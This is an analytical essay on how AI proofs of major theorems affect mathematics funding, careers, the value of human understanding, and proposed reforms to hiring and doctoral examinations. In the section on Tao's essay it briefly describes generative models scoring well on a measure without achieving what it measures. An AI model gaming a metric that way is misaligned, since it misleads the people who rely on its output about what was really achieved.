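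Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026, barely less than the year before, instead of the $3.9 billion requested. Scientists still received far fewer grants. The main reason, according to a Nature report that Zhang cites, is that the White House is withholding $1 billion of NSF's budget for a project called Grand Research Challenges. Agency employees also blamed late distribution of money within NSF and disputes between Congress and the White House over which projects to favour, according to the Daily Bruin (2026). Unnamed sources in Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets* suspected that NSF was taking money from existing programmes to pay for X-Labs, a new $1.5 billion scheme for teams tackling problems that don't suit conventional academic or industrial laboratories. Congress had ordered that no NSF directorate be cut by more than 5% compared with 2024.

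*NSF Faces 55 Percent Cut* (Cummings, 2026) describes a budget request for fiscal year 2027 that would again reduce funding for the mathematical and physical sciences to $515 million. Senate appropriators have instead proposed a modest increase for NSF, but House appropriators have not. Congress has until 11 December to settle the dispute.

None of the universities, officials or analysts who explain these cuts cites AI's ability to prove theorems. This is only weak evidence that AI played no part, because a dean who expects to need fewer researchers can leave a post empty without giving a reason.

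Mathematicians can also lose their jobs when a university moves money to AI research. In 2021 Britain's University of Leicester proposed to end its research in pure mathematics, keeping some posts for teaching, so that it could invest in AI, computational modelling and data science. No language model could have done the mathematicians' research at the time. American mathematicians could lose funding in the same way if NSF moves it to AI projects, even if AI never proves another theorem. Zhang doesn't report how much of the withheld $1 billion would go to AI.

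International figures also suggest that the fall in PhD numbers has causes specific to the United States. The Business Standard's *Hard times for PhD degrees in US* cites a survey in which enrolment of new international graduate students fell by 19% in a year at American universities, but rose by 3% in the United Kingdom, where students have the same AI models, and by 5% in Europe. However, the survey covers all subjects and counts students rather than posts, so a British university could have recruited more of these students while employing fewer mathematicians.

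### What the White House proposes

Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame pointed Understanding AI to a White House report, *Science: A New Golden Age*, as an example of rhetoric that might lead to funding cuts. The report came out on 21 July 2026, two days after the Jacobian counterexample. In it, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argues that American research has become too dependent on "a narrow set of legacy institutions" (Kratsios, 2026). His first goal is a system that would "prioritize the individual scientist over legacy institutions".

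He would do this partly by funding people instead of projects, through portable graduate fellowships and longer grants. He would also fund a wider range of organisations, including X-Labs and independent institutes where researchers could pursue fundamental questions for many years. "Golden tickets" would let a single reviewer back an unconventional proposal that a panel might reject. The government would also curb the overhead payments that universities receive on top of each grant, where Kratsios thinks these support "administrative bloat".

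The mathematics case study comes much later, in a chapter on AI. It concerns formal proof, which Kratsios considers a model for other sciences because checking a proof is often far easier than finding one. His examples include a project begun in early 2024 to formalise the Prime Number Theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. After 18 months, more than twenty people had made progress but were still stuck on difficulties in complex analysis. A start-up using AI then completed the formalisation in three weeks.

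Kratsios does not propose cutting mathematicians. He writes that the profession "could grow to include orchestrators who design proof strategies", as well as specialists in particular fields and people skilled at directing AI. He means that mathematicians would do new kinds of work, not necessarily that there would be more of them. He never argues that AI has made mathematics departments unnecessary, and his complaints about legacy institutions apply to every science. Harris and Ochigame describe the document's contents accurately, but the two ideas are dozens of pages apart, and only a reader who connects them would see a threat to mathematicians.

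Another passage comes closer to Olson's fear. Kratsios expects the science of the coming decades to produce "knowledge that no single person fully grasps", checked by systems that no single person fully audits. He wants institutions that let people "trust what we cannot individually comprehend". He worries mainly that researchers will generate results faster than anyone can verify them, so he proposes prizes, standards and software for checking. He still leaves it to people to set directions, integrate findings and make judgements. But in his chapter on AI he writes much more about confirming results than about explaining them, and a funder who shared his priorities might pay for a Lean proof without paying anyone to understand it.

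Some of his proposals could help mathematicians, who usually need time more than equipment. A ten-year grant to a person would suit a mathematician absorbing a difficult theory much better than a three-year grant for promised results. The Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* welcomes the emphasis on longer grants and on people, which researchers who study science funding have promoted for years. But Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy expert at the University of Michigan, told Physics World that Kratsios and Trump "want to destroy universities". Her reading is harsher than the text, in which Kratsios calls universities essential for training scientists and pursuing fundamental questions. Still, if grants followed individuals out of universities, departments would have less money to support everyone else.

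Mathematicians may have more to fear from his views on foreign students. He writes that temporary visa holders made up around half of the 2024 doctoral graduates in computer science and mathematics at American universities who had confirmed plans, and that relying on them "sidelines American students". Because so many of its students come from abroad, mathematics would suffer more than most subjects if international applications fell further. American applicants could fill some of the empty places, but in 2026 universities were making fewer offers to them too.

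These recommendations cannot have caused the cuts of 2025. *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (McKenzie, 2026) explains that the accompanying memorandum sets priorities for fiscal year 2028. The memorandum gives agencies 90 days to write plans for carrying out several of the recommendations, so their effects on mathematics should start to show in future budgets.

### Does the new money pay for understanding?

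The grants NSF has cut paid for much of the work of absorption. Mathematicians rarely need laboratories, so their grants go largely to conferences, workshops, research institutes and young researchers. In 2025 NSF cancelled its funding for a research symposium of the Association for Women in Mathematics four business days before the event. The American Mathematical Society then offered $1 million in emergency grants, a little over 1% of the $81 million shortfall, to programmes that had lost federal money or were still waiting for an answer. John Meier, the society's chief executive, told Scientific American that some applicants couldn't prove they had lost their funding because their contacts at NSF had stopped replying.

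Much more money is going into AI for mathematics. Harris writes that Harmonic, a start-up that aims to build "mathematical superintelligence", has raised over a quarter of a billion dollars. NSF's mathematics division spends about that much in a year on all of mathematics. The comparison is rough, because a company raises investment over several years and has to earn it back, while NSF receives a new budget annually. But it suggests that public spending on mathematics is small compared with what investors will spend on trying to automate it.

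One way to judge this money is to ask whether it would achieve its purpose if nobody understood the resulting proofs. A workshop would fail, but a company that wanted to show that its model could reason might succeed if Lean accepted the proofs. Harris goes further, writing that Silicon Valley sees human mathematicians as dependent on "vaporous experiences like understanding that are of no commercial value". He doesn't show, however, that every company thinks this way. If OpenAI holds the workshops it has promised on its own results, they will achieve their purpose only if people understand those results.

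Avigad's NSF-funded institute at Carnegie Mellon is a better prospect because it aims to "empower mathematicians to take advantage of new technologies". Someone who learns to formalise a proof may also come to understand it better. But the institute focuses on the tools. A topologist who wants six months to read someone else's proof, with or without a computer, still needs an ordinary grant or a university job that leaves time for research.

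### Mathematicians who leave for companies

Universities can also lose mathematicians they want to keep. Kratsios writes that large companies pay salaries "tens or hundreds of times more than the academy", and AI companies have been recruiting people who can judge a proof. Jacob Tsimerman went to OpenAI's safety team. Ken Ono, a well-known number theorist, left academia for the start-up Axiom.

On 10 September, two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ono spoke to some 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that he told them they might be graduating into a profession that no longer exists. "You need to brace," he said. The audience was angry and interrupted every slide with questions. Ono works for a company whose prospects depend on AI doing mathematics well, so he has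 a stake in this forecast, although his decision to leave suggests that he believes it.

Tsimerman's move is the clearest example of AI drawing a mathematician out of research, and it happened without any funder withdrawing money. He expected AI to surpass professional mathematicians soon, and thought AI safety mattered more. An anonymous mathematics professor harshly criticized the decision in Coda Story. Other mathematicians told the publication they feared that promising young people would spend their careers refining companies' private algorithms.

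A few famous departures don't show that mathematicians are leaving in unusual numbers, since people have always left mathematics for better-paid work. A university that replaces a departing mathematician loses that person's expertise but keeps the research time, whereas one with a hiring freeze loses both. Federal cuts can also add to the departures. Meier worried in 2025 that young mathematicians would choose the private sector or another country because fellowships and postdoctoral posts were disappearing. If one of them now joins an AI company, a shortage of grants may be as much a cause as the company's offer.

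American departments usually advertise jobs in the autumn for the following year, so the current hiring season is the first since AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. The shortage of federal money affects other sciences too, so a fall in mathematics jobs alone would not show that AI was the cause. Stronger evidence would be mathematics departments cutting posts faster than chemistry departments at the same universities. Doctoral admissions will allow a similar comparison in the spring. At George Washington University, applications for the restored places in mathematics are due by 15 January.

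## What would be lost if theorems were proved but few people understood them?

If universities cut mathematicians' research time, the public loses out only if mathematicians' understanding gave it something that a large store of correct theorems could not. Mathematicians disagree about what that is. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker asks whether society values mathematicians for their theorems or for teaching students to think. He answers that it values both, but he thinks the profession has long treated one as a proxy for the other without considering how they differ.

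### Is understanding the aim of mathematics?

Bryna Kra's view that a proof nobody understands does not enter the literature has support from 25 Fields medallists. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, they issued a declaration that called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. Tao (2026) introduced the declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

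Terence Tao, one of the 25, had argued this at length in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. In the essay based on it, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), he asks readers to assume that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research at a reasonable cost. He then asks what mathematicians want from research. His partial list includes solving problems, developing theories, understanding the world, training the next generation, sustaining a community and creating works of lasting beauty. Progress on one goal used to bring progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem would invent a technique, other researchers would form a community around it, students would learn it and somebody would write the textbook. So mathematicians could aim at one or two goals and leave the rest unstated.

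Tao expects AI to separate these goals. He cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Generative models are optimized to produce output that looks satisfactory, so they are unusually good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is supposed to measure. AI companies also profit from achievements they can advertise.

Tao then starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible and adds a requirement each time that goal falls short. On its own, it rewards wrong proofs, like the supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians regularly get by email, so he adds verification. People may not understand a verified proof, so he adds clear exposition. Even a clear proof contributes little if nobody uses it, so he adds digestion and acceptance by other mathematicians. Finally, somebody has to state the result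 in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the most suitable one and fit the result into the standard theory. Tao calls this last stage "canonicalization" and considers it the slowest and most valuable. So far, AI has mainly sped up the first two stages, finding proofs and verifying them.

Tao said at the congress that mathematicians were "very, very close" to having a major result, proved and verified, that no human could explain, according to Understanding AI. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which passes Lean's checks but is hard for experts to follow, nearly fit that description in September.

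Tao makes a strong case that the number of problems solved is a poor measure of progress. But it doesn't follow that understanding matters more than everything else on his list. Timothy Gowers agreed with much of the medallists' declaration but refused to sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum, with mathematicians who want above all to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that at one end, and those who want understanding and solve problems to get it at the other. He did not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), written after a workshop, similarly warns against simple generalisations about what mathematicians value.

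In *After Math*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) try to make understanding part of what counts as a solution. They distinguish logical proof, which a machine can check, from intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can grasp and use. In the past, a proof was usually both. De Toffoli and Duede think OpenAI has given an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a solution.

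At least one funder, though a private one, has said in writing that it wants understanding as well as certainty. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prizes, says it wants a proof for Navier–Stokes because a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". De Toffoli and Duede can cite this if their argument seems to be only about the word "solve", since most people would say that a correct proof solves a problem.

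### Knowledge that survives only in people

Gowers worries that mathematical culture could die out. In his July post *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he imagines a world without AI in which a pandemic kills every mathematician and nobody else. The books and papers survive, but nobody knows what to do with them, and reviving the subject takes decades. He then imagines a world with AI in which nobody dies, but people are no longer motivated to spend years becoming experts. After a decade or two, the literature has grown vastly, but no community of experts understands it. Almost all of mathematics has become like today's forgotten areas, which exist only in old papers that nobody reads.

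The comparison is weak because the survivors of the pandemic have only books, whereas people in the second story also have AI models that might explain any theorem to anyone who asked. Reviving the subject could therefore take much less than decades. Gowers himself asks what would be wrong with a world in which AI had solved a great many problems, the proofs were certainly correct and a model could explain each one well. He distrusts the obvious answer, that it would take much of the fun out of mathematics, because everyone would have to do mathematics the hard way for the pleasure of "a tiny fraction of the world's population". He thinks people taught by private AI tutors would lose mathematics as a collective endeavour, but he concedes that a model could in principle restore even that by teaching many people the same topics.

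A better reason to keep human experts is that society would otherwise depend on the models. If most mathematical understanding were inside commercial software, people would need that software to stay available, affordable and trustworthy, and few could tell if it stopped being trustworthy. *Will it be a golden age or a dark age for mathematics* (Maggi, 2026) uses "dark age" for a future in which scientific output rises spectacularly in the short term while independent human science declines.

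It is also uncertain how much people can learn from explanations alone. Max Weinreich, who opposes all use of AI in mathematics, argues in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians come to understand an argument properly by writing it up. He compares people who pass on AI's explanations of AI's proofs to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves to the other. The novice will either win one game and lose the other or draw both, but nobody would find the win impressive. Weinreich notes that even Tao's "digestion" of the Jacobian counterexample, by Tao's own account, reported an AI's thoughts. However, Tao could judge whether those thoughts were right, which the novice could not do with a grandmaster's move.

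Tao also warns in the essay that an explanation can be too polished to learn from. When people write proofs, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows the reader where the difficulty lies. Tao reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered with frustrated notes when he was much younger. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

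Gowers had a similar experience when he was about 11 and tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and so on. The cubes 0, 1, 8, 27, 64 give 1, 7, 19, 37, then 6, 12, 18, then 6, 6. He noticed that repeated differences of *n*th powers always end in the constant *n*!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. He never proved the theorem, but when a teacher later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better for having discovered them himself.

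Gowers tells this story to show that people learn by struggling with a problem even if they fail to solve it. But Euler had settled the case of cubes over 200 years earlier, so the story also shows that people can learn this way from a problem that has already been solved. Children can still struggle with problems that AI has solved, as long as they don't look up the answer. AI puts more pressure on doctoral students, who are supposed to struggle with unsolved problems and need a publishable result.

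### Finding uses for new mathematics

In his October 2026 blog post *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a more practical reason for people to understand the new mathematics. He suggested that those who do would find uses for its ideas.

Mathematicians have already used techniques from an AI's proof to solve another problem, which they could do because others had explained those techniques. On a panel recorded for Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Alex Kontorovich said that a week after OpenAI's model refuted the unit distance conjecture, people used its techniques to settle the sum-product problem. That problem concerns how few different sums and products a set of numbers can produce.

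Uses outside mathematics take longer to appear. Tao writes that many applications become feasible only once people have fully digested a theory. Kontorovich gives the example of Euclid's parallel postulate. Whether it followed from the other postulates seemed esoteric, but the attempt to find out led, some 2,000 years later, to Einstein's general theory of relativity. This example supports research driven by curiosity, but funders do not plan that far ahead.

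Thomas Koberda's reply to Kontorovich, that another AI might put unread theorems to use, applies here too. Tao observes that today's models depend on theories that people spent centuries putting in order, because those theories are their training data. Future models, however, may be able to work from theories of their own. People may still keep an advantage in finding uses for theorems. In *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from October, Tao (2026) contrasts AI's astounding ability to solve mathematical problems with its weaker performance on tasks that depend on the real world or for which data are scarce. Finding a use for a theorem is often a task of this kind. An engineer may know from experience that a factory has a problem that nobody has written down. If the engineer or a colleague also understands the relevant mathematics, they can apply it to the problem. No one knows how long people will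 keep this advantage.

### Directing and checking AI

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* holds that expert knowledge is essential for using mathematics effectively and for finding significant new questions. Many mathematicians would add that somebody has to check what AI produces. If nobody understood the proofs, people would have to trust that AI had got them right.

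Formal proof weakens this argument, because Lean can certify a proof that no person has read. Gowers says he used an AI system to formalise a complicated paper without knowing any Lean. He considers unreliable arguments less of a problem now than when the Leiden group met in September 2025. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant, but a small staff of specialists might do that for the most important theorems.

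Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the theorem describes the real world. Suppose a company has a formal proof that a control system for a chemical plant will keep the pressure below a safe limit. The proof is about equations, and someone has to judge whether those equations describe the plant. The engineers who judge this need mathematical training, but few of them need to understand research in pure mathematics.

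Human experts are harder to replace in choosing what AI should work on. Gowers thinks mathematicians have a lot of power over this, because when they say a model can do one thing but not another, companies feel challenged to make it do the other. That power depends on AI companies wanting to impress mathematicians, so it may not last. Kontorovich thinks companies value theorems mainly for marketing, and he expects them to turn fairly soon to products that are useful to more people. Choosing questions also takes far fewer people than answering them used to.

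### Litt's library

Daniel Litt thinks mathematicians would have plenty to do even if AI had answered everything. In *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, posted on his website in February 2026, he imagines a library with proofs of every theorem and excellent guides who can take a visitor to the answer to any question and explain it.

Understanding AI quotes Litt as saying that a mathematician there would be "unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work". The job, he writes, "would not be done, not even close". The mathematician would ask how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the Hodge conjecture, then their own pet obsession, which for Litt is the Grothendieck–Katz *p*-curvature conjecture, and would work on each answer until they understood it.

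The Langlands program is a vast set of conjectures linking number theory with other areas of mathematics. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) says that even if AI had solved every problem in the program, it would be as naive to say that AI had solved number theory as to say that the periodic table solved chemistry.

Litt's thought experiment is a good argument against the idea that mathematicians would have nothing left to do, but the visitor to his library is already a mathematician. Someone spent years teaching this person why the Hodge conjecture is worth asking about, and someone is presumably paying for their time in the library. The guides seem to be free, whereas the companies that own the best AI models charge for using them. The visitor also proves no new theorems, since the library already has them all, and so would have no new results to show a hiring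 committee that counts theorems.

Universities pay classicists to read Homer, so it wouldn't be absurd to pay mathematicians to read proofs that already exist. But those mathematicians would probably receive the thinner funding of the humanities. *Navigating the AI crisis* states what Litt's story assumes: whatever mathematics is for, people can't achieve it without ample opportunity to study and think about it. Returning to the subject in September, Litt wrote that there would be more need for human mathematicians than ever "if we value human understanding". Most mathematicians do value it, but other people decide their budgets.

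### The case for knowledge, whoever finds it

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, thinks many of his colleagues confuse fears for their jobs with the purpose of research. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that mathematicians should aim to increase public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries. He objects to proposals to ban AI from mathematics or to reserve certain problems for people.

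Juhász asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks, but who say that the understanding they gain from running experiments is what really matters. He also compares opponents of AI to a coachman who sees the first cars and insists that the real goal of travel is to enjoy the scenery. He argues that keeping AI away from mathematical problems harms the public if those problems matter to it, and that if they don't, people may ask why anyone pays mathematicians to study them. Juhász believes that they do matter, and notes that researchers have applied differential equations and topology to detecting and treating cancer.

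The comparison with cancer suits some mathematics better than the rest. A drug can cure a patient who doesn't know how it works, and a faster algorithm runs just as well if nobody understands it. But a theorem about prime numbers is usually of no use until someone learns an idea from it. Juhász also leaves out a third possibility, that the answer to a problem is of little use but the attempt to find it is valuable. Kontorovich says that hardly anyone needed to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true, but that people working on it discovered a great deal of important mathematics.

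Baker quotes Tao as saying that most problems in pure mathematics are of this kind, and that solving them prematurely with AI can set the subject back. Juhász replies that most solved problems lead to deeper questions. The evidence from 2026 suggests that Juhász is right about results people could understand, such as the unit distance counterexample, which gave them new methods and new work. The older example of foliations supports Tao.

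Juhász also notices that people began calling famous problems mere proxies for theory once AI could solve them. The view is much older. Thurston published his essay in 1994, and Gowers wrote about the two attitudes a quarter of a century ago. But Juhász is right that journals and prize committees rewarded people for solving old problems, and a sceptical minister could reasonably ask why mathematicians honoured that work for so long if the problems were only proxies.

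None of this is an argument for cutting mathematicians' pay. Juhász wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, and he thinks studying AI's results can add to their understanding. He could consistently oppose any effort to stop AI from finding proofs and support paying people to read them.

### Would people carry on, as they did in chess?

Computers have long been better at chess than any human, but people still play it, and Baker expects mathematicians to continue for the same reason. De Toffoli and Duede partly agree. They draw on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who distinguishes the aim of a game, which is to win, from the purpose of playing it. Hardly anyone plays Twister for the sake of winning, and someone can play a superb game of Go and lose. But De Toffoli and Duede call treating mathematics as a game an "unnecessary retreat", because mathematicians also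 build theories, connect distant subjects and teach.

Chess is also a weak comparison financially. Top players can earn a living because spectators and sponsors want to see people compete, but few people would watch mathematicians work. Amateurs could still keep some mathematics alive. Fermat was an amateur who worked as a magistrate, and AI tutors might make it much easier to study after work. But reaching the frontier of most mathematical fields takes years of study, whereas a beginner can enjoy chess on the first evening. Amateurs would probably choose number puzzles and other subjects that are quick to learn, and the most technical subjects would die out, as Gowers fears.

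### Reasons to do mathematics and reasons to pay for it

Baker thinks many mathematicians mainly value the "sense of illumination" that comes with proving a theorem or discovering a beautiful theory. This is an excellent reason to do mathematics, but people have equally good reasons to climb mountains and sing in choirs, and the public doesn't pay most of them a salary.

A taxpayer who has never enjoyed mathematics needs other reasons to fund mathematicians, and each reason would justify a different number of posts. Teaching justifies the most, but it justifies paying for research time only if researchers teach better than other people. Baker believes that those who devote their lives to mathematics are best suited to teach it, but offers no evidence. Finding uses for new ideas is a good reason to fund people in fields with likely applications, at least while AI is worse than people at finding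 those uses.

One reason to fund some experts in every field is to keep mathematical understanding independent of AI companies. That includes fields with no known use, since nobody knows which will matter. But a few dozen people in each field might be enough to teach their successors and catch one another's mistakes. The cultural value of mathematics is a reason to pay people who can share it with the public. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, told the congress panel that Martin Gardner, who wrote popular books and columns about mathematical puzzles, had probably advanced mathematics more than most people.

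Vakil also told the panel he worries that AI is a pretext for anti-intellectualism and for cuts to science. To resist such cuts, mathematicians can't rely on the number of theorems they prove. Weinreich asks how mathematicians can persuade politicians to fund them if research no longer requires mathematicians, and sees little reason "why a human should be paid to prompt a computer". Sanderson (2026) says in *If math is more than proof* that if outsiders wrongly believe proof-generating machines have made mathematicians obsolete, it is up to mathematicians to show them what else they contribute.

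## What changes to hiring, training and publishing have been proposed?

In his September essay, *A beginning for mathematics*, Daniel Litt writes that mathematicians are trying to produce and understand high-quality mathematics, and to produce high-quality mathematicians. He means both goals broadly, and thinks educating the public is a substantial part of the job. Mathematicians have pursued these goals mainly by proving theorems, and almost every paper and doctoral thesis has a main theorem.

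A company can now supply a great deal of good mathematics without training any mathematicians. If universities still want to produce mathematicians, they can no longer rely on a list of papers to recognise them. Some reformers propose considering candidates' other work, such as expositions, software and videos. Others propose testing directly what candidates understand. AI can help someone produce an exposition or a video almost as easily as a paper. It helps much less in an in-person exam at a blackboard, but these exams take up far more of mathematicians' time.

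In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Qi Guo (2026) of Renmin University of China proposes that committees still judge papers but exclude everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if the author worked it out by hand. The author would get credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a concept. A committee could apply this rule by giving the problem to a model and checking how much of the paper it reproduces.

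The result would depend on when the committee tried it. AI might be unable to produce a large part of a paper in 2025 but able to produce all of it in 2027, and nobody can plan six years of work towards tenure on that basis. For this reason, Litt advised against rewarding whatever AI still does badly.

### The two summits at Harvard

Litt and 23 other mathematicians met at Harvard on 17 and 18 September to discuss doctoral programmes, according to the web page *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (Harvard Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications, 2026). *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) reports that they recommended giving less weight to the dissertation text and more to in-person assessment and the thesis defence. A department could make this change without new funding, but it would take more of its examiners' time.

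The participants, all from leading research universities, offered their recommendations as a starting point for discussion in each department. Nobody represented the small public universities with few grants, where a dean could most easily cut research time.

The October summit on research brought together thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry on the 22nd and 23rd. Working groups covered evaluating and publishing research, coordinated action, open-source tools, formal proof, and collaboration with AI companies. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) makes ten main recommendations and encourages departments to act now on whatever they can, especially in reviewing and hiring. It doesn't sort the recommendations by cost, so the division in this table is an inference.

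**Recommendations of the October summit, by what they would require**

| Subject | What a department could do now | What would need new money |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Credit exposition, good questions, partial progress and formal proof | Little, apart from staff time |
| Hiring | Accept new evidence, such as explanatory videos | Little, apart from staff time |
| Early careers | Use the broader criteria in choosing students and postdocs | Funding for students and young researchers |
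| Repositories | Credit people who build and maintain them | Staff and computing to keep them running |
| Partnerships | Allow flexible leave and joint appointments | Lasting programmes with companies and government agencies |

The participants admit that many of the changes may temporarily add to the burden on faculty. That would leave professors less time for research.

### What committees would reward, and how applicants could game it

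The most radical recommendation is to stop giving most of the credit for a theorem to whoever proved it first, particularly when AI tools can produce the proof with relatively little work. The summit's participants also recommend giving credit to people who turn a verified AI proof of a significant result into mathematics that people can read.

Daniel Spielman explains in *The Big Reset in Mathematics* (Spielman, 2026) why people need an incentive to write clean versions of AI proofs. Some users have set up AI agents to collect conjectures from the web, pass them to other agents and post whatever those agents return. If a posted proof is wrong, anyone with a correct proof may feel obliged to find the mistake before publishing. If it is right but badly written, most people will rewrite it only if they expect credit.

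To provide that credit, the participants propose that anyone who uses a result in a paper cite the references that help readers most, which might not include the first proof. A hiring committee could then see whose explanations other mathematicians rely on. But friends can agree to cite one another, and people can use AI to mass-produce expositions as well as theorems. If committees began counting expositions, applicants would soon submit long lists of them, and some applicants would list expositions they had not read.

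The participants would also credit the expertise that someone gains from an independent proof, even if AI has already produced the same result. Guo would give that person no credit. Guo's rule makes some sense for a journal, because a second copy of a proof may add little to the literature. But a department is choosing a colleague, and it can learn a lot about a candidate from their ability to find a hard proof unaided. It is difficult, however, to establish that the candidate did find it unaided. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues wondered how hiring committees could recognise a smart applicant if AI could replicate the applicant's papers.

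Another suggestion is to let applicants leave their future plans out of research statements. The report gives no reason, but applicants may fear that a reader could give a good plan to a model. The colleagues who told Litt they had stopped discussing unfinished work had the same fear. Leaving plans out would protect applicants, but committees would lose some of the best evidence of whether someone asks interesting questions.

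In September, a working group at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing proposed that committees review at most three works per applicant. It also recommended chalk talks, in which candidates explain their work at a blackboard. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) proposes judging researchers by a few works they choose and giving weight to mentoring in hiring and promotion.

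Limiting each applicant to three works removes most of the reward for writing forty papers, but an applicant with forty AI-written papers can still submit the best three. The limit also leaves a lot to read. If 300 people applied for a post, assessing their 900 works at two hours each would take 1,800 hours, or about a year of one person's working time. The committee would therefore read closely only after drawing up a shortlist, which it might base on letters of recommendation and the names of universities. Applicants from less famous departments could then do worse than they do now.

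Mentoring is harder to fake, since a committee can ask former students what they learned. But the evidence takes years to accumulate, so it would help more with promotions than with hiring new PhDs.

### Examining a PhD when AI can write the thesis

Etingof and Gerovitch at MIT propose in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that departments rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations in hiring and graduate education. In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026), Glickenstein describes what such an examination could involve. Students may prepare with books, friends or AI, but during the examination they have to explain the mathematics themselves, answer questions about it and repair arguments that fail.

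For example, suppose a thesis consisted of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, and the examiners did not know whether the candidate or an AI model had written it. A real thesis would be much longer and harder, but the examiners could ask the same kinds of question.

The examiners first ask for the main idea of the proof. The candidate says to multiply the primes on a finite list together and add 1. Someone who had merely memorised the thesis could say this too, so an examiner asks whether the new number is always prime. It is for the shortest lists, since 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31. But 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031, which is 59 × 509. A candidate who understands the proof will realise that it still holds, because neither 59 nor 509 was on the list.

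Next, the examiners ask whether the proof generalises to show that infinitely many primes, such as 3, 7 and 11, leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The candidate can adapt Euclid's method by multiplying together any finite list of these primes, multiplying the result by 4 and subtracting 1. The new number is odd and leaves a remainder of 3. If all its prime factors left a remainder of 1, the number would too, so at least one factor leaves a remainder of 3. That factor cannot be on the list, because no prime on the list divides the new number.

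Finally, an examiner proposes a faulty method for finding more primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5 and 13, and asks what is wrong with it. The method is to multiply the listed primes together, multiply the result by 4 and add 1. The candidate might try the list containing only 5, which gives 4 × 5 + 1 = 21. This is 3 × 7, and both of those primes leave a remainder of 3. The product of two such primes leaves a remainder of 1, so the method need not produce a new prime of the right kind. There are infinitely many primes that leave a remainder of 1, but the proof needs another idea.

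Glickenstein also suggests asking students to read unfamiliar mathematics on the spot, and cites Hyman's proposal that they present their work again in another form, such as a picture or a plain-language explanation.

A student could game the examination by asking a model for a hundred likely questions and practising the answers. This is mostly harmless, since a student who can also handle unexpected follow-up questions after that practice has learned the proof. The examiners are a bigger weakness, because a supervisor who has worked with a student for five years will be reluctant to fail them, and examiners can mistake fluency for understanding, which favours confident speakers and people working in their first language.

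More frequent examinations may make students afraid to show confusion. Koberda and Kontorovich think students, especially early on, need room to get things wrong and to face hard questions about what they know, without treating each conversation as a test.

An oral defence also can't establish who did the research. A student who let AI write the thesis and then mastered every page could pass. Judged by Litt's second goal, the department would have produced a mathematician, or at least someone who understands one piece of mathematics very well. But a doctorate has traditionally certified that its holder can do original research. Departments that rely more on the defence will have to decide whether the doctorate should still certify that ability and, if so, how to test it.

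### Would applicants study more deeply?

Pal and Park, both at Harvard, used game theory to study how better tests might affect applicants. In their model, applicants have high, medium or low potential. Those with high or medium potential can either study their field deeply or study it superficially and use AI to write papers. Deep study takes more effort, and applicants of medium potential who choose it write few papers. Those with high potential write many papers either way. A committee sees only how many papers each applicant has and whether they passed a test, such as an interview.

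Applicants who understand their field always pass the test, while bluffers, who don't understand it, fail with probability τ, the test's accuracy. Let *W* be the value of the job to an applicant and δ the extra effort of deep study, measured in the same units. If committees hire applicants who have many papers and pass the test, an applicant with high potential gains *W* − δ from deep study, but only (1 − τ)*W* on average from bluffing. Deep study is worthwhile when τ*W* is at least δ. For example, if the extra effort equals a fifth of the value of the job, at least a fifth of bluffers have to fail the test.

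In the paper's numerical example, 30 of every 100 applicants have high potential, 50 have medium potential and 20 have low potential, and the test catches 90% of those who lack understanding. Suppose committees hire only people who pass and also have many papers, and only the 30 high-potential applicants study deeply. Five of the 50 medium-potential applicants pass without understanding their field, so 30 of the 35 people hired (86%) understand it. If committees instead hire everyone who passes, regardless of how many papers they have, the medium-potential applicants can study deeply too. Committees then hire 82 people, of whom 80 (98%) understand their field. If the test caught only half of those who lack understanding, the share of hires who understand their field would be 55% under the first policy and 89% under the second.

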